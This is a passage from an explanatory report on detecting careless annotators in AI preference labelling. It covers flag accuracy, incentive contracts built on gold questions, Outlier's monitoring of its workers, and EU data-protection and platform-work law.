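A platform should use one measure to decide whom to warn or pay and a different one to check whether the work has improved. The Scooter experiment, for example, used the detector to trigger the dog but relied on observers to measure gaming.

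For preference labelling, the second measure could be accuracy on a random sample of pairs with an error planted near the end of one answer. Suppose the share of flagged labels falls from 12% to 3% after a platform introduces its detector. If accuracy on the planted errors stays at 78%, workers have probably learned to avoid the detector. If it rises to 88%, the labels have probably improved, unless the platform has just removed the less accurate workers or assigned easier pairs. Comparing the same workers before and after, on pairs of similar difficulty, would help rule out those explanations.

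The platform would have to replace the planted pairs regularly and keep the results out of decisions about individual workers. Once workers realise that these pairs affect their income, they have a reason to look for them, and chatbots can help them find the errors. Keeping the results out of such decisions is difficult, because a manager who sees that someone failed nine of ten planted pairs will want to act on it. An evaluator could reduce this temptation by reporting only the average for each project.

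## Pay, exclusion and law once a worker is flagged

Before a platform acts on flags, it needs to know how often they are correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 annotators, the detector caught 80% of the careless ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, and most of its flags were wrong. If the same detector checked 1,000 work sessions, 50 of them careless, it would produce 135 flags, of which 40 (30%) would be correct.

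A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the platform acts only when two checks with these error rates both flag a session, it will act on 32 careless sessions (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 9.5 careful ones (950 × 0.1 × 0.1). About 77% of the sessions flagged twice are then careless, but the platform misses 18 careless sessions instead of 10.

Two flags on different sessions are much weaker evidence. If each session has a 10% chance of a false flag, a careful worker has a 61% chance of getting at least two in 20 sessions. A "two strikes" rule would therefore catch most careful workers within a few weeks.

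### Errors that repeat

In practice, detectors tend to repeat the same mistakes about the same people. Someone working in a second language needs longer for every pair. A blind annotator may use a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and never move the mouse. Tablets have no cursor to record.

Suppose 50 of the 950 careful sessions come from people whom any check on timing or mouse movement will flag, and each check flags 5% of the other 900 by chance. Each check still flags 95 careful sessions, so its error rate is unchanged. But two such checks would both flag about 52 careful sessions, including all 50 from this group, and only 38% of the sessions flagged by both would be careless.

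In this example, a third check would lower the share of correct flags to 34%, because it would miss more careless sessions and still flag the same 50 careful ones. If all the mistakes were independent, it would raise the share to 96%. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as answers on clear-cut pairs. Platforms could also let workers report a screen reader or an unusual device without explaining why they use it.

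### What each level of accuracy supports

Whether a flag justifies an action depends on how much harm the action does when the flag is wrong. If acting against a careful worker is h times as bad as leaving a careless session alone, the platform should act only when

share of flags that are right > h / (1 + h)

The values of h below are rough judgements, and other people may reasonably choose different ones.

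| Action | h | Correct flags needed | One check (30%) | Two independent checks (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the worker and buy a second label | 1/4 | 20% | Enough | Enough |
| Pay the worker but discard the labels | 1 | 50% | Not enough | Enough |
| Send a warning and invite a reply | 2 | 67% | Not enough | Enough |
| End the worker's contract | 20 | 95% | Not enough | Not enough |

Buying second labels for all 135 flagged sessions would add 13.5% to the cost of labelling and cover 40 of the 50 careless sessions. The developer would pay for the false flags. If the platform instead withheld payment for the flagged sessions, at $15 each, it would save $600 on careless work and take $1,425 from workers who had done the job properly.

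Dismissal needs evidence beyond a log, for example repeated failures on clear-cut pairs together with a conversation in which the worker can explain them.

Tutoring software can manage with much less accurate detectors because a flag usually leads to help. When the software featuring Scooter, a cartoon dog, wrongly flagged a student, the student did a few extra exercises and may have learned something from them. Some students in Quezon City even tried to get flagged. An annotation platform could similarly respond to a first flag with paid practice on pairs that come with explanations. This would help both careless annotators and those who lack skill, so the platform wouldn't need to tell them apart.

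### Paying for checked work

A platform can also reward good work without deciding who is careless. Two papers from 2025 treat preference labelling as a contract between a company and a worker who would rather put in less effort. The company can't see how much effort the worker makes, so it has to base pay only on the results of n checked tasks.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract with two levels of pay. Everyone receives a base amount, and those who do well enough on gold questions also receive a bonus. The worker knows the rule and chooses the effort θ that maximises

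average value of the pay − cost of effort θ

In an invented example, a worker answers 100 gold questions and gets a $10 bonus for at least 80 right answers. The table shows how the chance of a bonus depends on the worker's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | $9.99 |
| 85% | 93% | $9.30 |
| 80% | 56% | $5.60 |

A worker whose accuracy drops from 90% to 85% loses about 70 cents on average, so many would choose the easier 85%. Dropping further to 80% loses them another $3.70. To get 90% accuracy, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 90%, and then some workers who are 90% accurate will miss the bonus by chance.

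This is the reasoning behind the main theorem of Liu, Cai and colleagues. If a worker's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, extra gold questions would quickly remove almost all the luck from the result, at an exponential rate. But workers adjust their effort to the pass mark. The theorem shows that some contract can induce the effort the company wants while the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to

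1 / √(n log n)

No contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. Increasing the number of gold questions from 25 to 100 divides this quantity by only 2.4. The luck also matters to the company, because workers in the model dislike uncertain pay and must be compensated for it.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They judge each by how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. With the two-level bonus, this loss shrinks at the rate above. With proportional pay it shrinks as 1/n, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides it by 4, and no other form of contract improves on that rate. Earlier work favoured two-level bonuses, but it assumed workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The newer assumption, that effort varies continuously, seems closer to annotation work,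 because annotators can skim slightly more or less.

Proportional pay also penalizes unlucky workers less. At 10 cents per correct gold answer, one mistake costs a worker 10 cents, whereas under the two-level bonus it can cost $10.

Both papers assume that workers who try harder do better on the checks. The link is weak if the gold questions are matters of taste or easy to recognise as checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to choose candidates, taking the pairs on which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of six public datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Experts could then remove unsuitable candidates, which matters because a reward model may be confident for bad reasons. If it favours long answers,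 workers who always pick the longer answer will earn a bonus on the gold questions.

The researchers tested the approach with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some checks were gold questions chosen by the reward model, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". They then compared the accuracy of people who passed every check with that of people who failed at least one, using the ordinary pairs. The accuracy gap was larger for the gold questions than for the instruction checks.

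That result supports using realistic gold questions to identify good annotators. It doesn't show how much a bonus improves anyone's work, because the study compared two kinds of question. It also doesn't separate carelessness from lack of skill, since a careful person who judges poorly would fail the realistic questions but pass an instruction to click the first option.

### Conditions that produce careless work

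Some platforms pay in a way that encourages haste. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, describes a report on Outlier by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works, which interviewed 35 European workers. Tasks usually had a time limit of about 20 minutes, and workers who exceeded it received half the pay.

A worker who finishes a $10 task in 20 minutes earns $30 an hour, about what Outlier's recruitment campaigns had promised. One who takes 25 minutes gets only $5 for the same task, or $12 an hour, so anyone still reading after 19 minutes has a strong reason to stop and guess.

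Outlier releases tasks in batches to many workers at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. Waiting for the next batch is unpaid. One former worker told Carrer that she finished each task as fast as she could and immediately started another, because otherwise someone else would take the work. Average earnings were about €1,200 a month, 30% below the local cost of living.

Thirty-five interviews can't show how common these experiences are among more than 900,000 workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. However, respondents to the larger American survey by the Communications Workers of America made similar complaints about unclear metrics and inadequate training.

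Unclear scoring also makes flags hard to correct, because a worker who doesn't know which behaviour caused a suspension can't explain it or avoid repeating it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker who compared model answers, then lost access to their account and received no pay.

### The complaints against Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company that runs Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands each received one complaint, and Austria's received two. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority leads the case.

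The complaints allege that Outlier violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by placing advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, making workers repeat biometric identity checks, and not answering their requests for their own data (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

The alleged tracking is as detailed as any described in research on careless crowd work. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Carrer gives a lower count of 16 monitoring programs. noyb also says that companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive information about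 the workers, though this sharing has no obvious use in checking labels.

Scale AI told The Register, a technology news site, that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate. According to Popular AI, the company also said that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidential material and ensures accurate pay, and that it doesn't sell workers' data. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by November 3.

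The concern about fraud is reasonable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling access to Outlier accounts, so the person doing the work may not be the one who passed the entry tests. Identity checks can detect that, but they can't show whether the account's real owner is reading carefully. Scale AI's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, Fraud* also describes models that look for misuse by analysing "behavioral and content signals" from the company's workers.

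Outlier has a separate screen-monitoring tool with public rules. According to a notice dated August 19, 2026, reported by Popular AI, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. The company normally deletes screenshots after seven days and may keep video for 90. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. By the reasoning above, penalizing someone over one screenshot would be justified only if such detections were almost never wrong. That might be true when a screenshot shows someone copying confidential material into a public forum, but a screenshot of an idle screen would not justify a penalty.

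Popular AI reports that four people asked for their data and got no reply. This matters most to workers who want to contest a flag, because without the log they can't show that a four-minute pause happened on the longest text of the day, or that the tracker stopped recording when the browser crashed.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers contractors as well as employees. A platform needs a legal basis for collecting a log. Consent is a doubtful basis because workers must give it freely, and they have little freedom to refuse if refusing means losing paid work. Outlier instead cites "legitimate interests" in its notice, which requires the company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. Workers can refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

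A platform can defend the weighing more easily if it collects only the data it needs. The answers and the time spent on each pair are enough for many of the checks in the research literature. A replayable video of the session needs a stronger justification, especially since adding detailed event logs to a worker's record raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

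Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account and the income from it would probably qualify. There are exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the worker reach a human, state their case and contest the result.

Having a person merely approve the machine's output doesn't satisfy the rule. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's deactivations of several drivers for suspected fraud were automated decisions, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A vendor that sells carelessness scores to a platform may therefore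 have duties of its own.

At ten minutes per flag, a meaningful review of the 135 flags in the first example would take 22.5 hours for every 1,000 sessions. The reviewer also needs evidence besides the log, or they will see only the same long pause that caused the detector's error.

Enforcement has been uneven. The Progressive Post, a European political magazine, blames this partly on workers' lack of clear information about how companies use their data. Britain has similar rules. *Can you hold three fingers in front of your face*, a guide from the law firm BCLP, lists the safeguards as transparency and the chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The British regulator contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, then wrote to 16 organisations with recommendations, including better monitoring for bias.

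### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, including work done entirely online. Its rules on automated monitoring also protect genuine freelancers. A platform that organises annotation work done in the EU must follow them even if it is based elsewhere.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported that decision or a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. A platform that withholds pay because of a flag would therefore have to explain the flag, which is easier with a rule such as "18 seconds on a 900-word pair" than with the output of a random forest.

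Platforms must not use automated monitoring in a way that puts undue pressure on workers who are legally employees. Halving someone's pay after 20 minutes might count as undue pressure.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an annotator's rights now depend on whether their country has passed the necessary law and on that law's terms.

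### Inferring a worker's state of mind

The directive also forbids platforms from processing personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. It isn't clear how this applies to carelessness. A record that someone spent 18 seconds on a long pair describes behaviour, while a 70% probability that the person was bored describes a state of mind. "Disengaged" could describe either, and courts will have to decide what the ban covers.

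The rule could also prevent well-meant monitoring. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for signs that distressing material has changed how annotators judge. Running it on individual workers would mean trying to infer their psychological state. A platform could avoid much of the problem by limiting everyone's exposure to such material instead of trying to identify who is suffering.

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than the directive's because it covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, the way someone types is biometric data, but what they write is not.

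The AI Act's ban therefore probably doesn't cover a detector that uses only answers and the time per pair, but it probably does cover one that infers frustration from typing rhythm, and it might cover one that does so from mouse movements. Calling the output "attention" may not avoid the ban, since the guidelines give a school's use of emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention as an example of a banned practice. Applying some of the tutoring research on boredom and concentration to webcam or keystroke data in European schools would need care for the same reason.

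Under the Act, physical states such as fatigue don't count as emotions, so a platform could look for tired annotators without breaking this ban. The directive's rule on psychological states might still apply.

### Workers outside these rules

The directive protects people who work in the EU, but much of the industry's labour is elsewhere. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found content moderation operations, which often overlap with data labelling, in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, reports that data work is concentrated in places with high youth unemployment and weak legal safeguards. An annotator there who loses an account to a false flag may have no right to an explanation and little chance of finding similar work, so the platform's rules for reviewing flags may be the only protection.
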